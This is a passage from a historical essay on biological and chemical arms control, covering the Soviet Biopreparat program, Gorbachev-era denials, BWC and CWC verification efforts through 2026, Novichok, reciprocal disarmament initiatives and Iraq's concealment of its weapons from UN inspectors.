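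A second senior defector, Ken Alibek, followed in 1992. As Biopreparat's deputy director, he had seen far more of the program than Pasechnik. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* gives his estimate that about 70,000 people worked on it, some 40,000 of them in Biopreparat. Only about 9,000 of the Biopreparat staff were scientists and engineers, so the larger figures are a better measure of the organization's size than of the number of weapons experts.

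Alibek is less reliable on matters outside his own work, such as the disputed wartime attack near Stalingrad. Leitenberg also found no evidence for the biological warheads on intercontinental missiles that Alibek described. Pasechnik, other scientists and Soviet documents support the outline of the program independently of Alibek.

### Gorbachev's denials

The Soviet leadership had been discussing the program before Pasechnik left. Politburo papers that refer to it as "Special Problems" go back to November 1986, according to Leitenberg. They proposed destroying the stockpiles and keeping the rest of the program, but destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989.

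Pasechnik's defection started an argument about how much to admit. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information. In the papers that followed, which Hoffman published, Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that an exchange would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said about never having had biological weapons. The next day a deputy foreign minister withdrew the proposal and blamed "unfortunate ambiguous wording".

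The British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest on 14 May 1990. Leitenberg puts it in mid-March, but a Soviet official's notes of the meeting carry the May date. A day later, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, wrote Mikhail Gorbachev a letter that gave a very selective history of the program. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials were lying to each other as well as to foreigners.

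Two days after that letter, US Secretary of State James Baker rode with the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, to see a monastery at Zagorsk, outside Moscow. The town was also home to a military institute that developed viruses as weapons. In the car Baker gave Shevardnadze a paper on the program. Shevardnadze "didn't think it could be so" but promised to check. In late July his colleagues met in Zaikov's office to draft his reply, and on 1 August he told Baker, "We have no biological weapons." He hinted in his memoirs that he had lied.

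How much Gorbachev knew is still in dispute. Leitenberg is certain from the Politburo papers that Gorbachev knew about the illegal program and denied it to President George H. W. Bush, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and Baker. Hoffman considers Gorbachev's role before May 1990 unclear. Zaikov's letter proves that Gorbachev knew something by 15 May, so his later denials were dishonest. His officials had probably misled him about the program's size, however.

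Leitenberg counts as many as 15 occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which senior British and American officials pressed Moscow to close the program, each time without success. Both governments now knew about the program, but they were also negotiating with Gorbachev over Germany and the end of the Cold War, and they kept their protests private. Gorbachev was losing control of his country and had moved closer to the hard-liners, who would have resented an attack on a military program.

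Because of this pressure, British and American experts were able to tour Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and they left more suspicious than before. David Kelly, one of the British inspectors, later said that technical staff at the Koltsovo institute in Siberia had admitted to smallpox research and that senior officials had then contradicted them. Only two laboratories, in Atlanta and Moscow, had international permission to hold the virus. The visit shows that inspectors can learn a good deal even when their hosts are determined to hide things, but these inspectors knew from Pasechnik's account where to go and what to ask.

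Soviet experts, including Alibek, made a return visit to the United States in December 1991. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), he wrote that the dilapidated sites convinced him the American program had ended, but that his superiors still wanted a report to the contrary. His account suggests that inspection can persuade an inspector without changing a government's official position.

### Yeltsin's admission and the three-power visits

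After Boris Yeltsin took charge of an independent Russia in January 1992, American pressure led him to publicly acknowledge the program, which Gorbachev had denied. He ordered an end to it in April, and in May he said that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

Yeltsin apparently thought a decree would be enough to end the program. He had promised Bush and the British prime minister that he would dismiss the officers who ran it, but the men who had advised him to continue it kept their jobs. New defectors reported that the work continued. In September 1992 Britain and the United States obtained a Trilateral Statement, in which Russia agreed to open its military biological sites.

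They never got into those sites. In 1993 and 1994 the three countries exchanged visits to non-military facilities, and Russian teams toured plants belonging to the American drug company Pfizer. The countries then had to agree on rules for visits to military laboratories, but Leitenberg says the Russian negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Yeltsin had lost interest despite repeated appeals from President Bill Clinton.

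The arrangement collapsed partly because of how it began. Russia had admitted to a violation and was being asked to prove that it had stopped, but the Statement gave the two sides reciprocal rights, which allowed Russian officials to treat American and British facilities as equally suspect. The Statement also set no penalty for delay. Clinton had much other business with Yeltsin, including removing nuclear weapons from other former Soviet republics, and a quarrel over laboratories could have endangered it.

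Funding secured more access to laboratories than the Statement did. From 1994, an international science center in Moscow, financed by Russia, the United States, the European Union and others, gave grants to former biological weapons scientists. Most grants were worth about $400 to $700 a month, when some senior scientists were not even receiving their $100 salaries. Issues in Science and Technology reports that 1,055 biologists were getting the grants by early 1999. Some members of Congress feared that the grants were keeping weapons teams together. Supporters answered that the scientists would work on dangerous germs anyway and that joint projects gave Americans access to formerly top-secret laboratories.

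Leitenberg's later assessment mostly favors the supporters. Western aid secured access to the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites and gave reasonable assurance that they were doing civilian work. Hardly any weapons expertise seems to have spread abroad. But the aid worked because these institutes needed foreign money. American and Russian officers agreed in principle in December 1998 to visit each other's military biodefense sites, yet the three main Russian military laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

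### Why a laboratory visit may not settle the matter

Even if inspectors had entered those laboratories, they would have faced the problem that worried Nixon's advisers, that defensive and offensive research look much alike. The two differ in quantities, weapons, military plans and, above all, intent.

The United States was itself an example. On 4 September 2001 the New York Times revealed three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, without live germs. A Pentagon agency had built a small production plant from commercial equipment to see whether anyone would notice. Another Pentagon agency planned to recreate a modified anthrax strain developed by Russian scientists, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it.

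Officials called all three projects defensive, and the secret order that carried out Nixon's decision had allowed offensive research for defensive purposes. Some former officials thought that building the bomb broke the BWC anyway, because the treaty forbids weapons designed for hostile use and makes no exception for testing them. The government had also left the projects out of the annual biodefense reports that BWC parties exchange. There is no evidence that the United States wanted an arsenal, but a Russian officer who discovered a bomb, a plant and a plan for modified anthrax would have had good reason to think it did.

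The two-state model shows how much information a state loses to this ambiguity. In the earlier example, the state put the chance of a hidden program at 40 percent. If inspectors would find such a program 70 percent of the time and never raised a false alarm, finding nothing could lower that estimate to about 17 percent.

Suppose instead that inspectors also see something suspicious at half of all innocent biodefense programs. A clean inspection now lowers the estimate only to about 29 percent, above the 25 percent threshold, so the state still builds. A suspicious finding raises it only to about 48 percent. The state learns little from either result, even though the inspectors are just as good at finding real programs as before. Inspectors would do better if they could compare what they saw with honest declarations, purchasing records and several years of earlier visits, because these make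 innocent work easier to explain.

The US State Department (2025) has the same difficulty with Iran, where it has trouble distinguishing some permitted research and drug production from work that the treaty would prohibit. It believes that Iran has kept the option of making biological weapons on demand, but does not know whether the country's leaders ever ordered this.

### The inspection protocol of 2001

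In 1987 BWC parties began exchanging annual reports on their laboratories and other relevant activities, known as confidence-building measures. The reports are a political commitment, and no inspectors check them. Even in 2024, when a record of more than 110 parties submitted reports, over a third of the treaty's 186 parties did not. China has reported every year since 1989 without mentioning the offensive program that the State Department believes it had until at least the late 1980s.

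The discoveries in Russia encouraged parties to the Biological Weapons Convention to seek stronger measures. From 1995 an Ad Hoc Group negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare certain facilities and accept visits to them, and would have allowed investigations of suspected violations. The group's *Rolling Text of a Protocol to the Convention* shows how hard it was to reach agreement. Diplomats put disputed words in square brackets, and in this draft even the headings of the articles on general provisions and definitions were bracketed.

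In July 2001 President George W. Bush's administration rejected the protocol, and the negotiations stopped. According to the National Security Archive, the administration's concerns included the exposure of defensive studies and confidential business information. Drug companies feared that inspectors would take their trade secrets. The administration also argued that the protocol would not catch cheats. Thomson had made the same argument about inspections in 1969.

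The three secret projects became public six weeks later. Their disclosure made the objection about defensive studies easier to understand, but it also weakened it. If American projects looked offensive to outsiders, the United States stood to gain from an accepted procedure for explaining them.

The critics also overstated the case that inspections would be useless. Soviet hosts had prepared for the visits of January 1991 and still aroused suspicion. To hide cheating at a declared plant, a government must keep the plant's records, staff and equipment consistent with its cover story year after year. That makes cheating harder even if no single visit exposes it. The critics had a stronger case about undeclared sites. Inspectors following a list would not have found a secret program elsewhere without a tip, and a clean report might have given false reassurance. Still, the administration did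 not offer a better inspection system instead, and the BWC went without serious talks on verification for two decades.

### The talks since 2022

In 2022 the treaty's ninth review conference set up a working group. The conference's president, Leonardo Bencini, stressed that the group could discuss any subject again, including verification and legally binding measures (Dando and Whitby, 2024). The group works by consensus, so any one country can block the result.

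President Donald Trump seemed to change the American position in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC and would pioneer an AI verification system that everyone could trust. Software might help analysts compare declarations with scientific papers, trade records and satellite images. But it could not supply data from a laboratory that its owner keeps closed, and using it to find an unusual equipment purchase would not make the buyer's intent any clearer.

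The proposal did not lead the United States to accept binding inspections. At the working group's session of August 2026, American delegates questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Russia and Iran had raised objections in earlier sessions. Russia wanted the treaty's annual reports to cover military laboratories abroad, in line with its accusations about American-supported laboratories in former Soviet republics. Countries also had an old dispute over export controls, which some importing countries regard as a way to deny them technology.

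By the end of August delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the text. But under the group's rules no part is final until the whole is, and the remaining disputes included how decisions would be made. The draft would create one body to review developments in science, another to promote international cooperation, and a further working group to discuss possible verification measures. Even full agreement would therefore lead to more talks about inspections without providing any inspectors. Bencini still warned that without an agreement the process could collapse and waste years of work.

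The tenth session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, had scheduled it to end on 11 December. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a video message that the BWC provides no way to verify compliance. He urged them to agree on the report that week so that the 2027 review conference could act on it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

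The Secretary-General can already investigate alleged use of biological weapons through a separate UN mechanism, which does roughly what Britain wanted its 1969 draft to do. The mechanism covers only use, so it would not help an investigator find out what goes on in a closed laboratory. In October 2026 Russia and 17 other countries called for a review of the mechanism, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026).

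### American doubts about Russia

The American assessment of whether Russia has a biological weapons program has changed several times, while Russia's military laboratories have stayed closed to outsiders. In 2005 the State Department charged that Russia "continues to maintain an offensive [biological weapons] program" (Arms Control Today, 2005). For much of the 2010s its public reports said only that it was unclear whether Russian activities broke the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2021 the department again charged that Russia had an offensive program.

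The State Department's April 2025 report repeats that charge. The department assesses that Russia has an offensive program in violation of the BWC, and that Russia absorbed the Soviet program instead of dismantling it. It describes the resulting program as highly capable and able to produce and deploy biological weapons. The conclusion is much stronger than the public evidence for it. The report cites expensive renovations at the military institute in Sergiyev Posad, the town called Zagorsk when Baker and Shevardnadze drove there. It also cites Russian laws against disclosing information about the Soviet program, and annual declarations that never mention the defense ministry's sites.

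Secrecy and new buildings would fit a hidden weapons program, but a secretive government might also renovate a defensive laboratory without showing it to anyone. The State Department may have better evidence that it cannot publish, and its similar accusation in 1984 turned out to be right. In 2014 Leitenberg, who had studied the program for longer than almost anyone outside it, wrote that there was no way of knowing whether the closed laboratories were still doing offensive work. The two governments did not discuss the matter in 2024.

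## Chemical weapons and the answers to one-sided cuts, 1969 to 2023

The United States kept its chemical weapons when it gave up its biological ones in 1969, but it made no new chemical weapons for the next 18 years. The Soviet Union kept producing them for most of that time. Both countries eventually agreed to destroy their arsenals under the CWC, which, unlike the BWC, provides for inspections.

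### Why commanders wanted chemical weapons

Armies knew from experience what gas could do. Every major power used it in the First World War, where it caused roughly 10 percent of casualties, and about a tenth of those gas casualties were fatal (Leitenberg, *A History of the Soviet and Russian Chemical Weapons Program*, 2019).

In October 1969 the National Security Council staff took chemical weapons more seriously than lethal biological ones, for which they saw no clear military use. Nerve gas acts very quickly, so it suits a battlefield. It also slows an enemy down, because soldiers who expect it have to wear masks and cumbersome protective clothing. The main argument for an American arsenal was that a reply in kind would force the attacker to fight under the same handicap. The staff also had better evidence of a chemical threat than of a biological one, since American agencies generally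 agreed that Soviet chemical forces in Europe were stronger than American ones.

Nuclear weapons were a poorer substitute for chemical weapons than for biological ones. If Soviet forces used gas in an otherwise conventional war, a president without chemical weapons would have to fight on at a disadvantage or start a nuclear war. In the two-state model, much more of the damage *d* therefore remained despite nuclear weapons than in the biological case.

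The staff still doubted the argument, which depended on a war in Europe that involved gas but not nuclear weapons. Nobody had estimated how likely such a war was. An army might put on protective clothing before starting a gas attack, so retaliating with gas would add little to its burden. Opponents of the arsenal also thought a nuclear threat might deter a gas attack better if the United States had no gas of its own to use instead.

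### A pause in production

Supporters of new chemical weapons later described the American halt as a gesture to Moscow. *Deterring Chemical War* (1983), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, presents it as a unilateral step to prepare the way for negotiations. The foundation's *U.S. Chemical Weapons Are Needed to Deter Moscow's Poison Arsenal* (1986) adds that the United States hoped the Soviet Union would stop too.

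The records of 1969 suggest a more ordinary reason, which is that the Pentagon meant to resume production once it had a better weapon. Laird's office recommended "no production until binary weapons are developed". A binary weapon carries two relatively safe chemicals that form a nerve agent only on the way to the target, so it is less dangerous to store and move, which mattered after the leak on Okinawa. Nixon's order, as the National Security Council recorded it, did not mention a production halt. The halt was therefore closer to a moratorium than a renunciation.

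Laird later saw a diplomatic use for it. According to a State Department summary, he recommended a treaty against producing lethal chemicals for weapons or transferring them. Such a treaty would have required the Soviet Union to stop production, as the United States already had.

Congress made the pause much longer than the Pentagon wanted. By 1974 the army was ready to make binary artillery shells and asked for $5.8 million to set up a plant at Pine Bluff. The House of Representatives cut the money on 7 August by 218 votes to 186, according to a National Security Council staff paper. Congress also refused the Reagan administration's requests for production money three years in a row, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Push On by Pentagon to Wion Nerve Gas Approval*.

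The *Paper Prepared by the National Security Study Memorandum 192 Ad Hoc Group* reviewed how the halt in production had affected the arsenal. The United States still had about 22,400 tons of agent, more than the 18,000 to 20,000 tons the Joint Chiefs had once considered adequate. But about half of it was in storage containers rather than weapons, and only 2 percent was in West Germany, where a war was most likely. The group thought the United States could make very significant improvements with the agent it already had. Allied governments' reluctance to accept more stocks was at least as big a problem as the lack of new production.

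The Heritage Foundation argued in 1983 that the arsenal had steadily weakened. Age was a real concern by then, but the National Security Council staff had expected almost all the filled shells and bombs to stay usable through the 1980s.

The agencies disagreed in 1974 about what to do next. The Joint Chiefs wanted binary weapons. The State Department preferred to rely on the existing stockpile. The government's arms control agency wanted a ban on production, partly because it might discourage other countries from acquiring the weapons, even though nobody could reliably verify Soviet compliance. The council staff pointed out that Congress was already preventing American production, so the United States would give up little by accepting a ban that might restrain the Soviet Union. They also warned that making binary weapons might encourage the Soviet Union to expand its own program.

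### What the Soviet Union did

The Soviet Union built the world's largest chemical warfare infrastructure and made most known types of agent in huge quantities, according to NTI's *Russia Chemical Overview*. In 1974 the council staff wrote that they did not know the size or location of Soviet stocks or production plants. If the Soviets had quietly slowed production in response to the American halt, American officials would probably not have noticed.

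Soviet diplomats pressed for a complete ban, with each country using its own intelligence services to check compliance, while the United States wanted to settle verification first. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections of facilities that governments owned or controlled. A Soviet government publication, now in the Marxists Internet Archive, objected that this would expose all of Soviet industry but leave out most American chemical companies, which were private. The objection was fair, though Moscow had other reasons to dislike inspectors. The CWC later covered private industry as well.

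Gorbachev changed the Soviet position in April 1987, when he announced in Prague that the Soviet Union had stopped making chemical weapons and was building a plant to destroy them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Sow More Seeds of Content Over Europe*. That October, a delegation from 40 countries saw shells, bombs and grenades at a depot on the Volga, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Move Toward Pact to Ban Chemical Arms* reports.

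The Press' *Display of Soviet chemical weapons* (1987) gives two explanations for the change, and both could be true. The Soviet general Anatoly Kuntsevich said that other countries had complained his government was hiding something, and that secrecy was getting in the way of an agreement. Richard Butler, Australia's ambassador to the talks, thought Moscow was giving up its arsenal largely because the weapons were becoming obsolete.

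Late in 1987 Moscow declared that it had no more than 50,000 tons of chemical agent. It dismissed Western speculation of more than 250,000 tons, and perhaps as much as 700,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Disclose Size of Chemical Arms Stockpile*. Moscow also said Soviet experts believed the United States had about as much. The American stockpile was about half that size, so each side had exaggerated the other's. Russia later declared about 40,000 tons under the CWC. If that declaration was complete, the highest Western guess was more than 17 times the actual amount.

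Soviet chemists were also working on new nerve agents, now known as Novichok, in a secret program called Foliant. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist whose job had been to detect leaks from the program, revealed it in October 1991. Two other scientists, Lev Fedorov and Vladimir Uglev, confirmed his account, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Chemical Weapons*. Mirzayanov later called the work "a conspiracy against the future convention on chemical weapons", as Arab News' *The scientist who leaked Russia's Novichok 'conspiracy'* reports.

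A Russian text available in translation from FAS mentions a 1989 decree of the Soviet party and government on developing binary weapons. Gorbachev had announced an end to production, so the research did not strictly contradict him, but it made his announcement a poor guide to Soviet intentions. The research continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. In a newspaper report that Lowry (2018) reprints, scientists at the Moscow laboratory said they had never stopped looking for a more effective nerve gas, even as Russia helped present the CWC to the United Nations.

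### The return to production and the 1990 agreement

Congress eventually allowed binary weapons on strict conditions. The president had to certify that the military would permanently disable one usable old artillery shell for every new binary shell or bomb (U.S. Code, 1996), so the program could modernize the arsenal but not increase the number of weapons. A 1984 Soviet government publication in the Marxists Internet Archive described the same program as a buildup to five million munitions, costing more than $10 billion.

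The United States resumed producing chemical weapons in December 1987, eight months after Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union had stopped. Each country had halted production on its own, and neither halt had persuaded the other country to do the same.

Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed an agreement on 1 June 1990 to stop producing chemical weapons and start destroying their stocks by the end of 1992. After 2002 neither country was to have more than 5,000 metric tons. Within weeks, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney withdrew a request for about $140 million for production and prepared to close the plants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Prepares to Halt All Chemical Weapons Output*. The agreement never came into force. Russia later told the OPCW, which carries out CWC inspections, that American production had lasted until 1993, but the Department of War's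 *DoW Recovered Chemical Warfare Material (RCWM) Program* dates the end of the binary programs to 1990.

The return to production may have helped the United States get this agreement. Charles Flowerree, a former American negotiator, told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that both sides had compromised. The United States stopped production, which Moscow wanted, and Moscow accepted that each country could keep a small reserve for the time being. American negotiators would have had less to offer if the United States had not resumed production.

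But the Soviet Union had already announced its own halt and opened a depot before American production resumed. The prospect of binary weapons may have encouraged those steps, although Gorbachev was making concessions on many other weapons at the time. By 1990 the program was also a weak bargaining chip, since Congress would almost certainly have cancelled it anyway, according to a Senate aide. An opinion article in the Christian Science Monitor, *Laying Down the Chemical-Arms Sword*, argued that binary weapons had no practical military value and that European allies had rejected them.

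The halt was never a serious test of whether Moscow would reciprocate, because the United States kept its stockpile, went on developing a replacement and repeatedly asked Congress for money to make it. Soviet planners had good reason to conclude that the Pentagon lacked the votes in Congress, not that it had decided to stop. The Heritage Foundation's account implies that the halt failed, since the Soviet Union did not stop, but that assumes the halt was an offer. The halt also did no obvious harm to American security, since the United States still had thousands of tons of usable weapons and Soviet forces never attacked NATO with gas.

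### The Gulf War and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Iraq had used gas extensively in the 1980s but did not use it against the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. Baker, then secretary of state, later wrote that Bush had privately decided not to answer an Iraqi chemical attack with chemical or nuclear weapons. The coalition won with conventional forces, including precision weapons. Bidgood and Revill judge that the war decisively showed these weapons were effective. The United States now had a substitute for chemical weapons that it could use without starting a nuclear war.

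In May 1991 Bush promised that once a worldwide ban was in force, the United States would not use chemical weapons for any reason, even in retaliation. He also promised to destroy the whole stockpile within ten years of the ban taking effect, giving up his earlier demand to keep a small reserve until other countries had joined. Unlike Nixon's unilateral renunciation, this pledge depended on a treaty, but it removed a major obstacle to one, since smaller countries had little reason to disarm completely while the superpowers kept a reserve.

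Countries began signing the CWC in January 1993. The treaty forbids them to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Like the BWC, it defines the weapons by purpose, so it covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, even if the treaty doesn't list it.

Verification starts with declarations. Within 30 days of joining, a country must declare its stocks, any plants that have made chemical weapons since 1946, and its plans for destroying both. It must also report on civilian industry that makes or uses certain chemicals. OPCW inspectors then check the declared stocks, watch the destruction and make routine visits to civilian plants.

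Routine inspectors go only to declared sites, but any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The host cannot refuse, but it may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over which rooms the inspectors see. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No country asked for a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence, and if inspectors found nothing, the suspect would look innocent.

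Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared more than 72,000 tons of chemical weapons. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in September 2017. The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stocks in July 2023, 16 years after its original deadline. According to the US CDC, the last two of the nine American sites were due to finish decontamination and demolition in 2026.

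The United States gave up its biological weapons and got a treaty without inspections, then kept its chemical weapons and got a treaty that included them. This is weak evidence for keeping a weapon until a rival accepts inspectors, because the American chemical arsenal may not have been what led to the inspections. The two treaties were two decades apart, and in the meantime Gorbachev had accepted inspections for nuclear missiles as well. Inspectors can also count thousands of tons of chemical weapons, whereas a biological program may have very little in storage.

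### What the inspectors missed

In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stocks, a Novichok agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement, and Russia's ambassador to the OPCW denied that his country had ever worked on such a poison. Proekt (2018), a Russian investigative outlet, then published documents about the program and found a court ruling that confirmed a human test of one of its poisons.

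Russia had never declared its Novichok agents. Mirzayanov argued that they were missing from the treaty's lists because Russia had kept them secret. Inspectors checked the stocks Russia had declared, so they had no reason to come across these agents, and poisoning someone takes a far smaller quantity than an army would need. OPCW members added them to the lists in 2019, but the treaty had banned their use as weapons from the start.

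Three scientists had publicly described the program before the CWC opened for signature, so governments had been warned. The inspectors could not act on the scientists' accounts by themselves. Every CWC member had the right to demand an inspection of the laboratories, but none did, so the failure was at least as much political as technical.

The inspections still did a great deal for military security. Inspectors watched Russia destroy about 40,000 tons of chemical agent, enough for a major war. The capability they missed is known mainly from assassination attempts. Syria committed a graver breach by keeping part of its program after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013.

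### Gorbachev's moratorium and Bush's cuts

Two nuclear initiatives allow a closer look at why a rival responds to a one-sided step. On 10 June 1985 Gorbachev wrote to President Ronald Reagan proposing a joint halt to nuclear tests. On 28 July he told Reagan privately that the Soviet Union would stop testing on its own, and the next day he announced it on television. According to Bidgood and Revill, Jack Matlock, later the American ambassador in Moscow, called this "typical Soviet procedure when no agreement is expected".

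Reagan's officials treated their reply as publicity too. They hurried to invite Soviet experts to the Nevada test site before Gorbachev could make his announcement, and the Soviet news agency dismissed the invitation as a distraction.

The Americans also had more substantial objections. They remembered that Nikita Khrushchev had started a Soviet moratorium in 1958 and abruptly resumed testing three years later. Some suspected that Gorbachev wanted to obstruct Reagan's missile defense program, and a Soviet paper prepared for the 1986 Reykjavik summit suggests they were partly right. In December 1985 Reagan concluded that the United States would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, and a more tactful Soviet announcement could hardly have changed that.

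Gorbachev kept the moratorium for 19 months, during which the United States carried out more than 20 tests. He ended it after an American test in February 1987. But experts from the two countries had begun discussing test limits in July 1986, and in 1990 the governments ratified two testing treaties signed in the 1970s. Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped revive discussion of test limits.

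Bush's initiative of 27 September 1991 went much better. He promised to eliminate all American short-range nuclear weapons launched from the ground, remove those on surface ships and attack submarines, and take strategic bombers off alert. Gorbachev announced similar measures on 5 October and took 503 long-range missiles off alert. The American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, according to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*.

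Both governments had their own reasons to make these cuts. A failed coup in August had made Bush worry about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons, and he was under pressure to reduce a $200 billion budget deficit. He was prepared to act without a Soviet response. Many senior Soviet officials doubted that the offer was genuine, but the savings from Gorbachev's measures, about 11 billion roubles by a Soviet estimate, may have helped persuade them. In *Following START*, Fuhrmann and Early argue that Bush's personal willingness to take risks best explains the American initiative. That would explain the offer better than it would explain the Soviet response.

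Gorbachev's reply also included a new one-year moratorium on nuclear tests. This time it prompted a bill in Congress, and by October 1992 American law had halted testing for a year. Gorbachev had made nearly the same gesture in 1985, but now the Cold War was over and the United States had largely finished its buildup.

### The conditions for an answer

Bidgood and Revill suggest that a unilateral step is more likely to succeed if the two countries are at a similar stage of modernization, if the rival hears of it privately first, if the step is hard to reverse and if some trust already exists. The table applies these conditions to the nuclear, chemical and biological cases.

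| Initiative | Similar stage? | Private notice to the rival? | Hard to reverse? | Trust | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US biological renunciation, 1969 | No | None known | Yes | Low | Moscow signed a treaty and secretly expanded its program |
| US chemical production halt, 1969 | No | None known | No | Low | Moscow kept producing |
| Soviet test moratorium, 1985 | No | One day | No | Low | Washington kept testing |
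| Soviet chemical production halt, 1987 | No | None known | Partly | Growing | Washington started producing, then agreed to stop in 1990 |
| US nuclear cuts, 1991 | Yes | Briefing and telephone call | Partly | High | Moscow made similar cuts in about a week |

How hard a cut was to reverse is the worst predictor of how the rival responded. A step that is hard to reverse can reassure only a rival that is willing to believe it. Nixon's renunciation was the hardest of the five to reverse, and it drew the worst response.

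It is hard to judge whether private notice would have helped. Nixon could have briefed Moscow in 1969, but the double agent's reports would have contradicted him. In 1985 the Americans had reasons to keep testing that were unrelated to how they heard about the moratorium.

The outcome in all five cases is consistent with each side's stage of modernization. In 1969 the American biological program had matured using older methods, while Soviet scientists were about to promise their leaders something new from genetics. In 1987 the Soviet chemical arsenal was large and aging, and the United States was about to start making a new generation of weapons. A government is most willing to stop when it has little to gain from continuing, which is also when its rival is most likely to dismiss the step as little sacrifice. Two countries that finish modernizing at about the same time avoid this problem.

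Trust fits the outcomes almost as well, but five cases are too few to separate its effect from those of the other conditions. Only the 1991 cuts got a prompt and genuine answer, and they met all the conditions at least in part, so any of them could look essential. The conditions also influence one another, since leaders who trust each other are more likely to telephone first. Anyone who fills in such a table also already knows how each case ended, which could bias the ratings.

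A one-sided cut can also succeed without a prompt answer from the other side. Gorbachev needed one in 1985 because he wanted to restart arms control, which required the United States, but Nixon and Bush were ready to act alone.

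## Iraq, South Africa, Libya and Syria: giving up weapons and proving it, 1991 to 2026

Unlike Nixon and Bush, Saddam Hussein needed other governments to believe that he had disarmed. In 1991 his government secretly destroyed chemical and biological weapons that it had been hiding from UN inspectors, and in 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq to rid it of weapons that no longer existed. South Africa, Libya and Syria also gave up, or said they had given up, chemical or biological programs in these years. In all three countries, outsiders learned important facts about the programs only after the government had fallen.

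### Why Iraq wanted the weapons

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980 and used gas to offset Iran's much larger population. Saddam believed that chemical weapons had halted the Iranian ground offensives, according to the Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004). This American-led team had searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion and questioned Saddam and his officials in custody. Saddam also thought his weapons had kept the American-led coalition from marching on Baghdad in 1991, although the coalition's stated aim was only to free Kuwait.

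The biological program had no such record of success. By Iraq's later account, reported by the inspectors in the UN's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), a first institute opened in 1975, achieved little and closed in 1978. In the early 1980s a prominent microbiologist urged the government to try again, and in 1985 the defense ministry allowed the main chemical weapons establishment to do so. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq rushed to fill bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. Iraqi officials gave the inspectors two different reasons for having chemical and biological weapons: to offset a larger army, and to retaliate if someone attacked Baghdad with nuclear weapons.

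### Destruction without witnesses

In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its long-range missiles and its chemical and biological weapons, and to destroy them under international supervision. Iraq held back two-thirds of its operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons, according to an inspectors' briefing that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008) published. That summer it secretly destroyed most of what it had held back. In March 1992 it told the inspectors about the destruction, but it continued to deny that it had ever had biological weapons.

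Iraq's leaders had decided not to admit to the biological program, so they had to destroy the weapons, which were evidence of it. They did so in secret because destroying them in front of inspectors would have exposed the false declaration. In a letter to the Security Council in November 1997, Iraq said it had kept no written or visual records because "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody".

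Iraq then lied about the destruction too. It said it had destroyed 89 long-range missiles instead of the true 83, to help conceal that it had been building its own missile engines. It claimed to have destroyed 15 special warheads at a desert site on 9 July 1991, but an aerial photograph from that day showed no warheads there and no sign of destruction. It also said it had destroyed some missile launchers three months earlier than it really had, and it coached witnesses to support the false date until August 1997.

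After these lies, inspectors had little reason to believe the true part of Iraq's story. A government that has blown up its missiles and one that has hidden them can both show inspectors some scrap metal and a list. The inspectors had caught Iraq using a false list to hide something, so they had to doubt every other list. To prevent this problem, Patton and Podvig require a state to commit in advance to a published procedure, and Iraq did almost the opposite.

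### How accounting exposed the biological program

In March 1995 Iraq still maintained that its biological work had been a small defensive project with ten staff, but the inspectors already had reason to doubt this. According to the Middle East Policy Council, they had discovered late in 1994 that an Iraqi state purchasing agency had imported 39 tons of the material in which laboratories grow bacteria, supposedly for hospitals. Hospitals use little of it and buy it in small packages, but this shipment had come in large drums. Iraq replied that it had distributed the material around the country, and that it had been lost along with the paperwork in the uprisings of 1991 (Wright 1995).

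The inspectors made progress without finding a weapon by comparing what Iraq had bought with what it needed for its stated purpose, and asking where the rest had gone. That spring they convened a seminar of outside experts, who concluded that Iraq had an undeclared full-scale biological weapons program, according to the Washington Institute. On 1 July Iraq admitted to an offensive program but denied putting any of the agents it produced into weapons.

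On 7 August, Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the general who had run many of the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraq blamed him for hiding everything and invited the inspectors back. On 17 August it admitted to filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. Three days later an Iraqi minister directed the inspectors to a farm he said had belonged to Kamel, where they found more than half a million pages of documents in a locked chicken house.

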